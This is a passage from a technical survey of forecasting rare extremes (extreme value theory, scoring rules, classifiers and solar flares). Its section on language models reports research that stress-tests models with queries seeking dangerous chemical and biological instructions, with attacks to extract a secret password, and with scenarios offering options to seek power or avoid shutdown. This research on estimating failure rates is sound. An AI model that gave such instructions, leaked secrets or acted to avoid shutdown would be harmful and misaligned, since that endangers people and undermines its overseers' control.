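Its average is lowest when q is the true quantile, and that lowest average is the expected shortfall. In the hospital's worse week it is 220 plus about 18, or about 238. A judge who has a value for q can therefore score a forecast of expected shortfall as a forecast of the mean of an observable quantity. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that value-at-risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions that risk managers can usually expect to hold. However, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out, only pairs can be compared. If one bank's model has the better quantile and another's has the better expected shortfall, the score ranks the two pairs but doesn't show which shortfall forecast is better.

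### Beyond the largest value on record

None of the fitting methods above can produce a credible 1-in-10,000-day level from 1,000 days of data. A quantile forest reweights past outcomes, so it never forecasts a value above the largest of them. Minimizing the pinball loss for the 99.99% quantile over 1,000 past days returns the value from the busiest day on record. Forecasting beyond the record requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which *extreme value theory* supplies.

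Choose a high threshold u and look only at the *excesses*, the amounts by which outcomes exceed it. For most distributions in common use, as the threshold rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches the *generalised Pareto distribution*, in which

P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast large excesses become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−z/σ), and the probability halves each time z rises by a fixed amount. When ξ is positive, the tail is fat, and 1/ξ is the tail exponent α from the dispute about pandemics. When ξ is negative, outcomes cannot be more than σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

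The generalised Pareto family keeps its form as the threshold rises. If excesses over u follow it with scale σ and shape ξ, excesses over any higher threshold v follow it with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Suppose the scale is 20 at a threshold of 150. With a shape of 0, the average excess is 20 above that threshold and every higher one. With a shape of 0.2, the average excess is 25 above 150 and 50 above 250. Forecasters rely on this property when they extend a fit beyond the data.

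If outcomes exceed u with probability ζ, they exceed a higher level x with probability ζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for x gives the *return level*,

x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/p)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ × ln(ζ/p) when ξ is 0. Suppose a second hospital has more than 150 arrivals on 2% of days, and its excesses have a scale of 20. For the 1-in-1,000-day level, ζ/p is 0.02/0.001 = 20, and for the 1-in-100,000-day level it is 2,000.

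| Tail shape ξ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100-day level | 164 | 165 | 166 |
| 1-in-1,000-day level | 210 | 232 | 266 |
| Average arrivals on days above the 1-in-1,000-day level | 230 | 278 | 376 |
| 1-in-100,000-day level | 302 | 507 | 1,146 |

At the 1-in-100-day level the three shapes differ by two patients, so an ordinary check of the 99% quantile could not distinguish them. At the 1-in-100,000-day level, the highest figure is almost four times the lowest. The shape therefore matters most at the levels where the data provide the least information about it. The maximum likelihood estimate of the shape from k excesses has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. A thousand days at this hospital contain about 20 excesses, so if the true shape is 0.2, the standard error is 0.27, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring columns. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 576 excesses,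 or about 79 years of records.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold gives more excesses, but the generalised Pareto formula is only accurate far enough into the tail. In the first invented hospital, with a surge chance of 2% and a threshold of 110, about nine excesses in ten come from ordinary days, so a curve fitted to them mostly describes how busy ordinary days can get. A threshold of 150 would isolate the surges but leave only 20 excesses in 1,000 days.

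Forecasters often fit the distribution at many thresholds, plot the estimated shape, and look for the lowest threshold above which it stays roughly constant, since the true shape should not change as the threshold rises further. The estimates become noisier at higher thresholds, so the plot rarely shows clearly which one to use, and two careful analysts can choose differently.

If the record contains no surges, no choice of threshold helps. With a 2% chance of a surge each day, a 100-day record has a 13% chance of containing none. From such a record, an analyst could at best recover the 1-in-1,000-day level for ordinary days, about 131, whereas the true level is about 249. The theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises towards the end of the true distribution, but a sample from only one hump of that distribution gives no information about the other.

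### Putting the uncertainty into the forecast

The simplest extrapolation estimates the shape and scale, puts them into the formula and treats them as exact. A Bayesian forecaster instead considers a range of plausible shapes and scales, weights each pair by how well it fits, and averages the resulting predictive distributions.

Averaging over the shape makes a large difference far into the tail. Suppose the second hospital's analyst considers shapes of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 equally likely. Under the middle shape, the chance of more than 507 arrivals is 1 in 100,000. It is negligible under a shape of 0 but about 1 in 9,500 under a shape of 0.4, so the average is about 1 in 26,000. The 1-in-100,000-day level of the averaged distribution is about 780, well above the 507 from the middle shape. Uncertainty about the shape raises the forecast probability of an extreme surge because nearly all of that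 probability comes from the fat-tailed shapes.

Padoan and Rizzelli compare the two approaches on daily maximum temperatures in Milan in the summers from 1991 to 2023. They set the threshold at 34 °C, and the temperature exceeded it on 169 of 3,140 days. Maximum likelihood gives a shape of −0.34 and a scale of 1.65, which implies an upper limit of about 38.8 °C, half a degree above the record of 38.3 °C from August 2003. The Bayesian analysis gives a 95% interval for that limit from 38.4 °C to 42.5 °C.

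The maximum-likelihood and Bayesian methods agree near the data. Given that a day exceeds 34 °C, both put its temperature between 34.1 °C and about 37.5 °C with 95% probability. For days above a much higher threshold, three quarters of the way from 34 °C to the upper limit, the maximum-likelihood interval runs from 37.6 °C to 38.4 °C and the Bayesian one from 37.4 °C to 41.6 °C. A city that relied on the maximum-likelihood interval would be unprepared for 40 °C. That interval is narrower because it leaves out the uncertainty in the shape parameter, which 169 hot days determine poorly.

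Padoan and Rizzelli prove that both kinds of forecast become accurate as the record grows, including for the probabilities of events beyond the data. The Milan figures, even the Bayesian ones, should still be read cautiously because the analysis treats each summer day as an independent draw from one distribution. Hot days come in runs, so the 169 excesses contain less information than 169 independent ones would, and the climate has warmed since 1991.

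A return level also describes an average day, whereas a warning system needs a forecast for tomorrow. Padoan and Rizzelli adapt the method to data whose values depend on earlier ones. They first fit a time-series model for the expected value and, if needed, the current volatility. They then divide each past forecast error by the volatility at the time and fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the largest results. To forecast tomorrow's tail, they multiply by tomorrow's volatility and add tomorrow's expected value. The quantile then rises in volatile periods, while the shape of the tail, the hardest part to estimate, comes from the whole record.

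### Rare failures of language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because a safety test may use a thousand queries while a popular model answers billions. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen every day in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such failures by extrapolating from small tests.

Jones and colleagues can extrapolate even from a test with no failures because they measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still have a probability of one in a million. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of 0. Such a tail is a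 straight line on a plot of the score against the logarithm of its rarity, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

As an invented example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 8 in 10 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 4.5 in 100,000. Their natural logarithms are about −14 and −10. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, 10/14. The logarithm is therefore about −7.1 for one query in 10,000 and about −5.1 for one in 100,000. The developer can forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts, although no test query came close to that rate.

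In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to extract instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation to find exactly. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates.

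The tail method was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, and the baseline by 2.4. The tail method's forecast was too low 34% of the time and the baseline's 72%, and underestimates are dangerous in a safety test. The difference was much larger for forecasts of how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a fixed level, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the tail method and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the baseline. A curve fitted to every score mostly describes typical queries, and a small error at its upper end leads to a huge error in the forecast frequency.

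Some forecasts missed by much more than the average error. The tail method came within one order of magnitude of the true highest probability 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 on average. Forecasts based on ten points also depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test.

The method did about as well on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions for a Claude model working in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. The gap was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, on the questions where no test instructions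 had made the bad option the likelier choice, which are the ones a developer needs to forecast.

These experiments extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would take six. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, they also draw the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so they don't show what happens when users behave differently from testers.

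### Measuring the small probabilities

The extrapolation needs accurate probabilities for the worst test queries, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling* instead. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

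Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the worst query in a new set. If a share F(τ) of queries have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The forecasts were accurate when 30% of 7,725 queries served as the test set and the other 70% as the new set. This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the new set was little more than twice as large as the test set and the random split put paraphrases of the same question in both sets.

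Rewording a harmful question, without trying to trick the model, could change its harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the harm probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A test set with only one wording of each question can therefore miss most of the tail.

Other researchers estimate the small probabilities directly, without extrapolating. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unmodified model but repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break the event into a series of more likely steps, since a one-in-a-million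 event can be six successive one-in-ten events. On probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, their method mostly beat an older one when the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. The older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when the score treated underestimates as much worse.

### Changing the model so that the forecast works

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the straight-line forecast can fail badly on real queries. They took user prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

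They split the forecast errors into three parts. The first is random noise from the few points that determine the line, and with ten points it tends to make the forecast too high. The second comes from curvature, because a tail fatter than exponential rises above the line and a thinner one falls below it. The third arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. It always makes the forecast too low, just as a record without surge days puts the hospital's 1-in-1,000-day level at 131. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low, possibly because their queries for each substance all came from one prompt to one model, whereas real users supply many kinds of input, some of them rare.

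No forecaster can predict a kind of input if the test contains no evidence of it, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of that forecast. A further penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

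In the main language-model experiment, a 600-million-parameter model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract it, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

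The new training had a smaller advantage elsewhere. In a grid-based navigation game with rare trap-filled layouts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for a higher score. Correcting the forecast afterwards raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively. On the toxic prompts, a version of the new training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

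Making a model's tail risk easier to forecast does not necessarily make the model safer. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the safeguard that stops training from raising any prompt's risk, and kept the same split throughout, the squared forecast error still fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard in place, they also tested longer replies, because the training score covered only the first token of each reply and would have missed later leaks. The original version of a 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained version leaked it in none. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the method needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training. A developer therefore has to run large tests on some tasks before relying on small tests for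 similar ones.

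## Forecasting the probability of crossing a threshold

When one level matters most, such as 150 arrivals at the invented hospital, a forecaster can give the probability of exceeding it. A single day cannot prove this forecast wrong, because a 19% chance of overflow is compatible with either outcome. Forecasters therefore average a score over many days, and several common scores change greatly as the event gets rarer.

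### Scoring a rare event

Accuracy, the share of correct calls, already ranked a system that never warns first at the hospital, and it is useless for an event that happens on 1% of days. Never warning is then right on 99% of days, while a system that warns before nine events in ten and raises false alarms on only 5% of the other days is right on 95%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from mammography data in which a decision tree was right about 97% of the time and always predicting the more common class was right 97.68% of the time.

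The Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is p(1 − p) for a forecaster who states the base rate p every day, and the *Brier skill score* measures the improvement on that:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p)).

A skill score measured against the base rate is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a forecast that always gives the base rate, and negative for a forecast worse than the base rate. The *logarithmic score* of a stated probability f is −ln f when the event happens and −ln(1 − f) when it doesn't, so lower is better. The *Peirce skill score*, which solar physicists call the true skill statistic, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Random warnings score 0 on average.

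In the hospital example, 900 of the 1,000 mornings have a 5% chance of a surge and 100 have a 20% chance, and the forecaster always knows which chance applies. In the second column below, both chances are ten times smaller.

| | Overflow on 6.2% of mornings | Overflow on 0.62% of mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0562 | 0.00613 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.0581 | 0.00615 |
| Brier skill score | 0.032 | 0.003 |
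| Logarithmic score | 0.221 | 0.0366 |
| Logarithmic score of the base rate | 0.232 | 0.0376 |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Peirce skill score, warning on the 100 riskier mornings | 0.22 | 0.21 |

In both columns, the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and the riskier mornings are four times as risky. The Brier score falls to about a ninth of its value only because overflows are rarer, and the Brier skill score falls by a factor of ten. A low Brier score therefore doesn't mean that a forecast is good. A forecast can also have low skill without being bad. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes this point too, noting that perfect probabilities can score close to a constant base-rate forecast if the true risks are all close to the average.

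The AUC and the Peirce score barely change as events become rarer, because they depend on rates within the events and within the non-events, not on how many of each there are. They are therefore convenient for comparing events of different rarity, but they don't show how many false alarms there are. A hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give a Peirce score of 0.85 at any base rate, but precision is 15% at a base rate of 1% and under 2% at a base rate of 0.1%.

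The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for very small probabilities. If the true probability is p, forecasting f raises the expected Brier score by (f − p)², so only the absolute gap matters. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and compares forecasts of zero and 1 in 400. Zero is closer, so it gets the better Brier score, although it rules out something that will eventually happen. Under the logarithmic score, it gets an infinite penalty the first time the event occurs. Jewson concedes that the case against the Brier score rests on intuition and can't be proved. The logarithmic score has the opposite fault, since one event after a forecast of zero outweighs any number of good forecasts. The choice of score depends on how the forecast will be used. A manager who would act only above 10% loses nothing if the forecast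 is zero instead of 1 in 400, but an insurer who set premiums using the zero forecast would be ruined.

### Labels or measurements

Forecasters commonly estimate the probability with either a *classifier* or a *distributional model*. A classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, usually by minimizing the logarithmic score. For the hospital's overflows, these labels don't distinguish a day with 149 arrivals from one with 80, or a day with 151 from one with 260. A distributional model learns from the measured values and produces a predictive distribution, which the forecaster uses to calculate the probability of exceeding the threshold.

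Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, work out what this loss of information costs in a simple Gaussian model. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, which depends on the inputs, and unpredictable noise with a standard deviation σ. Both are normally distributed, and σ is constant and known. If the threshold is Q, the true probability of exceeding it in a given case is

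π = Φ((μ − Q)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The classifier estimates π directly. The distributional model has to estimate only μ, and because σ is known, its best fit is the one with the lowest squared error. In this model, then, the better route to the tail is an ordinary point forecast of the mean. The mean alone would seldom cross the threshold and so would seldom warn anyone, but the mean and the spread together determine the probability exactly.

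Most of the result follows from two approximations. With N training cases, the squared error of the estimated mean is proportional to σ²/N. A small error δ in the mean changes the probability by φ(z)δ/σ, where φ is the normal density and z is the distance from the mean to the threshold in units of σ. Far out in the tail, φ(z) is about πz and z² is about 2 ln(1/π), so the squared error of the distributional model's probability is proportional to

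π² × ln(1/π) / N.

The classifier gets nearly all its information from the events, and there are only about Np of them, where p is the base rate. Its squared error is proportional to

π² / (Np).

Dividing the distributional model's error by the classifier's and averaging over cases gives a ratio proportional to p ln(1/p). This quantity is 0.23 for a 10% event, 0.046 for a 1% event and 0.007 for a 0.1% event, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of about 33 as the event probability falls from 10% to 0.1%. With unlimited data both models would reach the true probability, so the distributional model's advantage comes entirely from having few events to learn from.

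Baggio and Muzy checked the formulas by training small neural networks on 30 simulated training sets of 65,536 cases each. At a base rate of 0.1%, each set contains about 65 events. As events became rarer, the errors followed the shape of the predicted curves, but the test did not check the curves' heights, which were fitted to the results. The distributional model's Peirce score kept rising as events became rarer, because the highest values in the simulated data mostly occur when the predictable part is large, which makes them easier to tell apart from ordinary cases. The classifier's Peirce score rose at first, then fell when there were too few events to train on.

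### Wind and rain in south-eastern France

Real weather does not meet the assumptions of the Gaussian model, so Baggio and Muzy also compared the two approaches on station records from 2016 to 2018, using 278 stations for wind speed and 268 for hourly rain. Both approaches forecast one to six hours ahead from recent readings at each station and its ten nearest neighbours, plus forecasts from two Météo-France weather models. They used the same neural network apart from its output and training penalty. For rain, the distributional model combined a probability of a dry hour with a lognormal distribution for the amount. The distributional approach needed only one network for all thresholds, whereas the classifier needed a new one for each.

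These are the results six hours ahead. The last column is the approximate score of a constant forecast at the event probability.

| Event probability | AUC, classifier | AUC, distributional | Log score, classifier | Log score, distributional | Log score, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 5% | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.199 |
| Wind, 0.5% | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
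| Rain, about 4% | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.168 |
| Rain, about 0.4% | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

The distributional model did better than the classifier in every comparison, and by more for rarer events. The largest gap in AUC was for the rarest rain, 0.941 against 0.872. For that rain, the classifier still ranked wet hours much better than chance, but its probabilities, taken at face value, were less accurate than the long-run frequency. Its logarithmic score was worse than that of a constant forecast, and its Brier skill score six hours ahead was negative.

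The results for wind were similar to those for the Gaussian model, with the distributional model's Peirce score rising as events became rarer. For rain six hours ahead, its score stayed at about 0.75, and the gap between it and the classifier widened only because the classifier got worse. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the inputs are better at separating wet hours from dry hours than heavy rain from extreme rain.

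There are two reasons to discount the exact scores. They pool the validation and test data, and nearly two thirds of the pooled cases come from the validation set, which was also used to decide when to stop training. This probably inflates the absolute scores more than it affects the comparison, because both approaches had the same advantage and Baggio and Muzy report the same ranking on each set separately. They also assigned whole days to the sets at random, so a two-day storm could appear in both the training and test data.

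The choice of distribution is a bigger worry. Three families for the rainfall amounts gave similar results, with one slightly behind, but all three were sensible choices for rain. A family that can't represent the tail could eliminate the advantage, as Baggio and Muzy acknowledge. Suppose the invented hospital's forecaster fits a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance in the better week, when the chance of a surge is 5%. It gives a 3.5% chance of more than 150 arrivals, close to the true 4.8%. But it predicts more than 250 arrivals on about one day in 400 million, when the true rate is about one in 420. A classifier with ten years of records would have about nine such days to learn from and could hardly do worse. Baggio and Muzy agreed, in a reply to a referee of an earlier version, *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026),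 that the formulas hold only under the specific assumptions of their model. The French data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Rebalancing the training data

Many forecasters keep the classifier but give events more influence in training. They can duplicate events (oversampling), discard non-events (undersampling) or weight each event more heavily in the training penalty (reweighting). A popular method called SMOTE creates artificial events by placing each one at a random point between a real event and one of its nearest neighbouring events.

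All of these change the base rate that the model learns. For a 1% event, training on equal numbers of events and non-events multiplies the predicted odds by 99, so a true probability of 1% comes out as 50%, and 5% comes out as 84%. In principle, the order of the cases stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. The system warns far more often at a cut-off of 50%, which looks like a great improvement to anyone who had been using that cut-off before. Lowering the cut-off on the original model would have had the same effect without distorting the probabilities.

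The evidence mostly supports this account. Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE on 110 datasets with six learning methods. Compared with no resampling, SMOTE improved the G-mean, which combines the hit rate with the share of non-events called correctly, in 83.5% of comparisons. It improved the AUC in only 49.7% and worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the cut-off without resampling gave a better G-mean than SMOTE. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found the same pattern in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Resampling lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

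If rebalancing changes only the share of events, the forecaster can undo it by dividing the predicted odds by 99. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that this works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE's synthetic events also change what a typical event looks like. The general remedy is *recalibration*, which means running the model on held-out data with the natural share of events and fitting a rising curve from its predicted probabilities to the observed frequencies. Liu measured calibration by the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of similar forecasts. Over five datasets, the error was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Recalibrating the SMOTE model reduced it to between 0.021 and 0.025.

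Recalibration also removed the gain from SMOTE. The AUC rose from 0.850 without resampling to 0.867 with SMOTE, then fell to 0.848 after recalibration, partly because the held-out data were no longer available for training. Liu didn't report a recalibrated model without SMOTE, which would have been the natural comparison. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not always fix the distortion. Recalibration also requires held-out events, and a forecaster of rare events has few to spare.

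Undersampling did the most harm on a dataset with 70 non-events per event, where the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a random sample of that size did just as badly. But the control sample was balanced too, and a model trained on any balanced sample predicts probabilities as if events were about as common as non-events. That is enough to explain an error of this size.

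### Solar flares

The scores of a reweighted model can be hard to interpret, as solar flare forecasts show. Astronomers classify flares by their X-ray brightness, with M ten times as bright as C and X ten times as bright as M. *EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) uses nine magnetic measurements to forecast whether a region of the Sun will produce a flare of at least a given class within 24, 48 or 72 hours. For flares of class M5 or above, its neural network had Peirce scores of 0.907, 0.936 and 0.966 at the three horizons, compared with 0.818, 0.736 and 0.729 for the strongest earlier model.

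The test set for the 72-hour forecasts has 104 cases that were followed by such a flare and 71,625 that were not. At a cut-off of 24%, the network gave a warning in all 104 and raised 115 false alarms. It was right in 99.84% of cases, but never forecasting a flare would have been right in 99.86%. Any score based on only 104 flare cases is uncertain, and because the measurements are 12 minutes apart, many of those cases may come from the same few flares.

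The network is trained mainly with a *focal loss*, which shrinks the penalty for cases the model already gets right. The loss is −(1 − f)² ln f for an event and −f² ln(1 − f) for a non-event. Easy non-events then add little to the total loss, so the rare flares have much more influence on training. But the focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. When the true probability is 1%, a forecast of about 15% minimizes the expected loss.

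Žilinskas and colleagues describe their network as well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.031 for M5 flares, the rarest they considered, at 24 hours. But only 0.22% of the test cases were followed by such a flare, so underestimates can account for at most 0.0022 of the error. The average stated probability must therefore have been at least 2.9%, about 13 times the true frequency. The network was excellent at ranking cases at this horizon, but its probabilities were worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, which would have had a Brier score of 0.0022 compared with the network's 0.003.

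Žilinskas and colleagues also replaced the focal loss with the ordinary logarithmic score, in a shorter training run for M5 flares at 72 hours. The calibration error fell from 0.011 to 0.0023 and the Brier score stayed at 0.0013, but the Peirce score fell from 0.746 to 0.209. They take this as proof that the focal loss matters, which may be right, but the drop could also come from their search for the best cut-off, which covered only 10% to 90%. For calibrated probabilities, the Peirce score is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate, here about 0.15%, because a warning for a case above the base rate is expected to add more to the hit rate than to the false-alarm rate. A well-calibrated model would seldom give a probability as high as 10% for such a rare event, so it would produce almost no warnings. The ablation results don't include the AUC, which would show whether the focal loss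 improved the ranking of cases or only moved the probabilities into the searched range.

### Reweighting a whole distribution

Distributional models can also give too little weight to rare cases. Peignon, Rossi and Thomas (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting in the Presence of Explosive Bubbles*, forecast simulated series that climb steeply and then crash. During a climb, the predictive distribution has two peaks, one for further growth and one for a crash. They used a *mixture-density network*, a neural network that outputs the weights and shapes of several overlapping distributions. Theirs combined two distributions with fat and possibly lopsided tails.

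They gave extreme observations a weight of √(D/E), where D is the number of observations and E the number of extremes, and applied it to both how often training drew each observation and its penalty. If 1% of observations are extreme, each counts 10 × 10 = 100 times as much as an ordinary one. They then corrected the resulting distortion using 10,000 held-out observations. For each, they recorded the outcome's position in its predictive distribution, trained a second model to predict that position from the recent past, and adjusted the density to match.

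After the correction, the 95% intervals contained 84% to 94% of outcomes in the two-humped cases. The forecast crash probabilities were mostly too low. Among forecasts of 10–20%, the crash rate was above 20% in six of eight settings, and among forecasts of 20–30%, it was above 30% in six of nine. Peignon and colleagues didn't test the network without reweighting or without recalibration, so their results don't show whether either step helped.

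### What the threshold leaves out

The hospital's threshold has a physical meaning because a 151st patient would have no bed, but many other thresholds are conventions. Baggio and Muzy set a separate threshold for each station so that "strong winds" are equally rare everywhere, though a speed that counts as strong at one station may be ordinary at another. A fixed speed would correspond more closely to damage, but strong winds would then be common on a ridge and very rare in a valley, making scores at the two stations hard to compare.

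How much the exact threshold matters depends on the distribution. In the hospital's worse week, when the chance of a surge is 20%, moving the threshold from 130 to 150 lowers the exceedance probability only from 20% to 19%, because few days fall between the distribution's two humps. Moving it from 200 to 250 lowers the probability from 10% to 1%.

The flare of 6 September 2017, on which Žilinskas and colleagues ran a separate test, was an X9.3, nearly 19 times as bright as an M5, but both get the same label. A separate network could be trained to classify each of several levels, but the resulting probabilities can be inconsistent, just as separately fitted quantiles sometimes cross. A distributional model avoids this and can also give the expected excess over the threshold, but it has to get the shape of the tail right.

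## When the tail holds information that the point forecast lacks

A forecast of the mean and a forecast of the tail can look very different and still contain the same information. Suppose a hospital's expected arrivals change from day to day, but the errors around the expected number always follow the same distribution. Arrivals are then Y = m + e, where m is the day's mean and e is the error. With H as the cumulative distribution function of the error, the probability of exceeding a threshold t is

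P(Y > t) = 1 − H(t − m),

which goes up whenever m goes up. Ranking days by their mean and ranking them by their exceedance probability therefore gives the same order, whatever the shape of H. Both forecasts have the same AUC, and every warning rule based on one has an exact counterpart based on the other. With normal errors, a standard deviation of 10 and a capacity of 150, warning when the mean passes 137 is the same rule as warning when the exceedance probability passes 10%. A mean of 127 corresponds to 1%, and a mean of 150 to 50%.

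Under this condition, Baggio and Muzy's distributional model needed only an estimate of the mean to beat a classifier. The emergency department where 10% more arrivals tripled the probability of overcrowding may also come close to meeting it.

The two rankings come apart when the spread or shape of the distribution changes as well:

| Arrivals that day | Mean | Chance of more than 150 |
|---|---|---|
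| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 100 | 3 in 10 million |
| Normal, standard deviation 30 | 100 | 5% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 110 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10% chance of a surge, otherwise ordinary | 110 | 9.5% |

The mean does not distinguish the first two days, and it ranks the third above the second, although the second is over a thousand times more likely to overflow. The second could be a quiet day at the start of a flu wave, and the third a busy Monday in summer.

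However, a change in the distribution's shape does not by itself mean that the tail holds information the mean lacks. In the original invented hospital, the shape changes as the surge chance rises from 5% to 20%, but the mean still ranks the mornings correctly by overflow risk. This is because only the surge chance varies, and it raises the mean and the exceedance probability together. A manager who kept records would learn that a mean of 120 goes with a 19% chance of overflow and could set the warning level accordingly. The manager who waited for the mean to reach 150 had enough information but set the cut-off too high.

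A tail forecast therefore improves the ranking only if days with the same mean can have different risks and the forecaster can tell those days apart in advance. How often both are true varies widely between fields.

### Financial returns

Daily share returns are the clearest case. If traders could reliably foresee a rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the price would rise today instead. The expected return for any one day is therefore close to zero and hard to predict. Trading does not remove predictable volatility in the same way. Volatility is predictable because large moves, up or down, tend to be followed by more large moves in either direction, a pattern known as *volatility clustering*.

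Economists often describe it with a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and on the square of today's return. For example, with returns in per cent:

tomorrow's variance = 0.02 + 0.10 × (today's return)² + 0.88 × today's variance.

The long-run variance is 1, so the usual standard deviation is 1%. On a normal day, the chance of losing more than 3% is about 1 in 740. After a 5% move in either direction, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 2.5 + 0.88 = 3.4, the standard deviation is 1.84%, and the chance of a loss above 3% is 5.2%. The excess variance then shrinks by 2% a day, taking about 34 trading days to halve. A bank that left its 99% value-at-risk at 2.33% would have about a one-in-ten chance of a loss above that limit on the day after the shock.

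Changes in the mean matter far less. Lowering the expected return by a tenth of a percentage point, a very large change for a single day, raises the chance of a 3% loss only from 0.13% to 0.19%.

Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026), in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, found volatility clustering, fat tails and partly predictable returns in six exchange-traded funds covering the broad share market, technology, fossil fuels, renewable energy and utilities. Their combination of a fat-tailed linear model and a neural network predicted returns better than conventional linear models, especially during the COVID-19 crash and the energy shock that followed the invasion of Ukraine. The point forecast thus has some value, and it seems to be most useful in the same turbulent periods when the tail forecast changes most.

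### Economic growth

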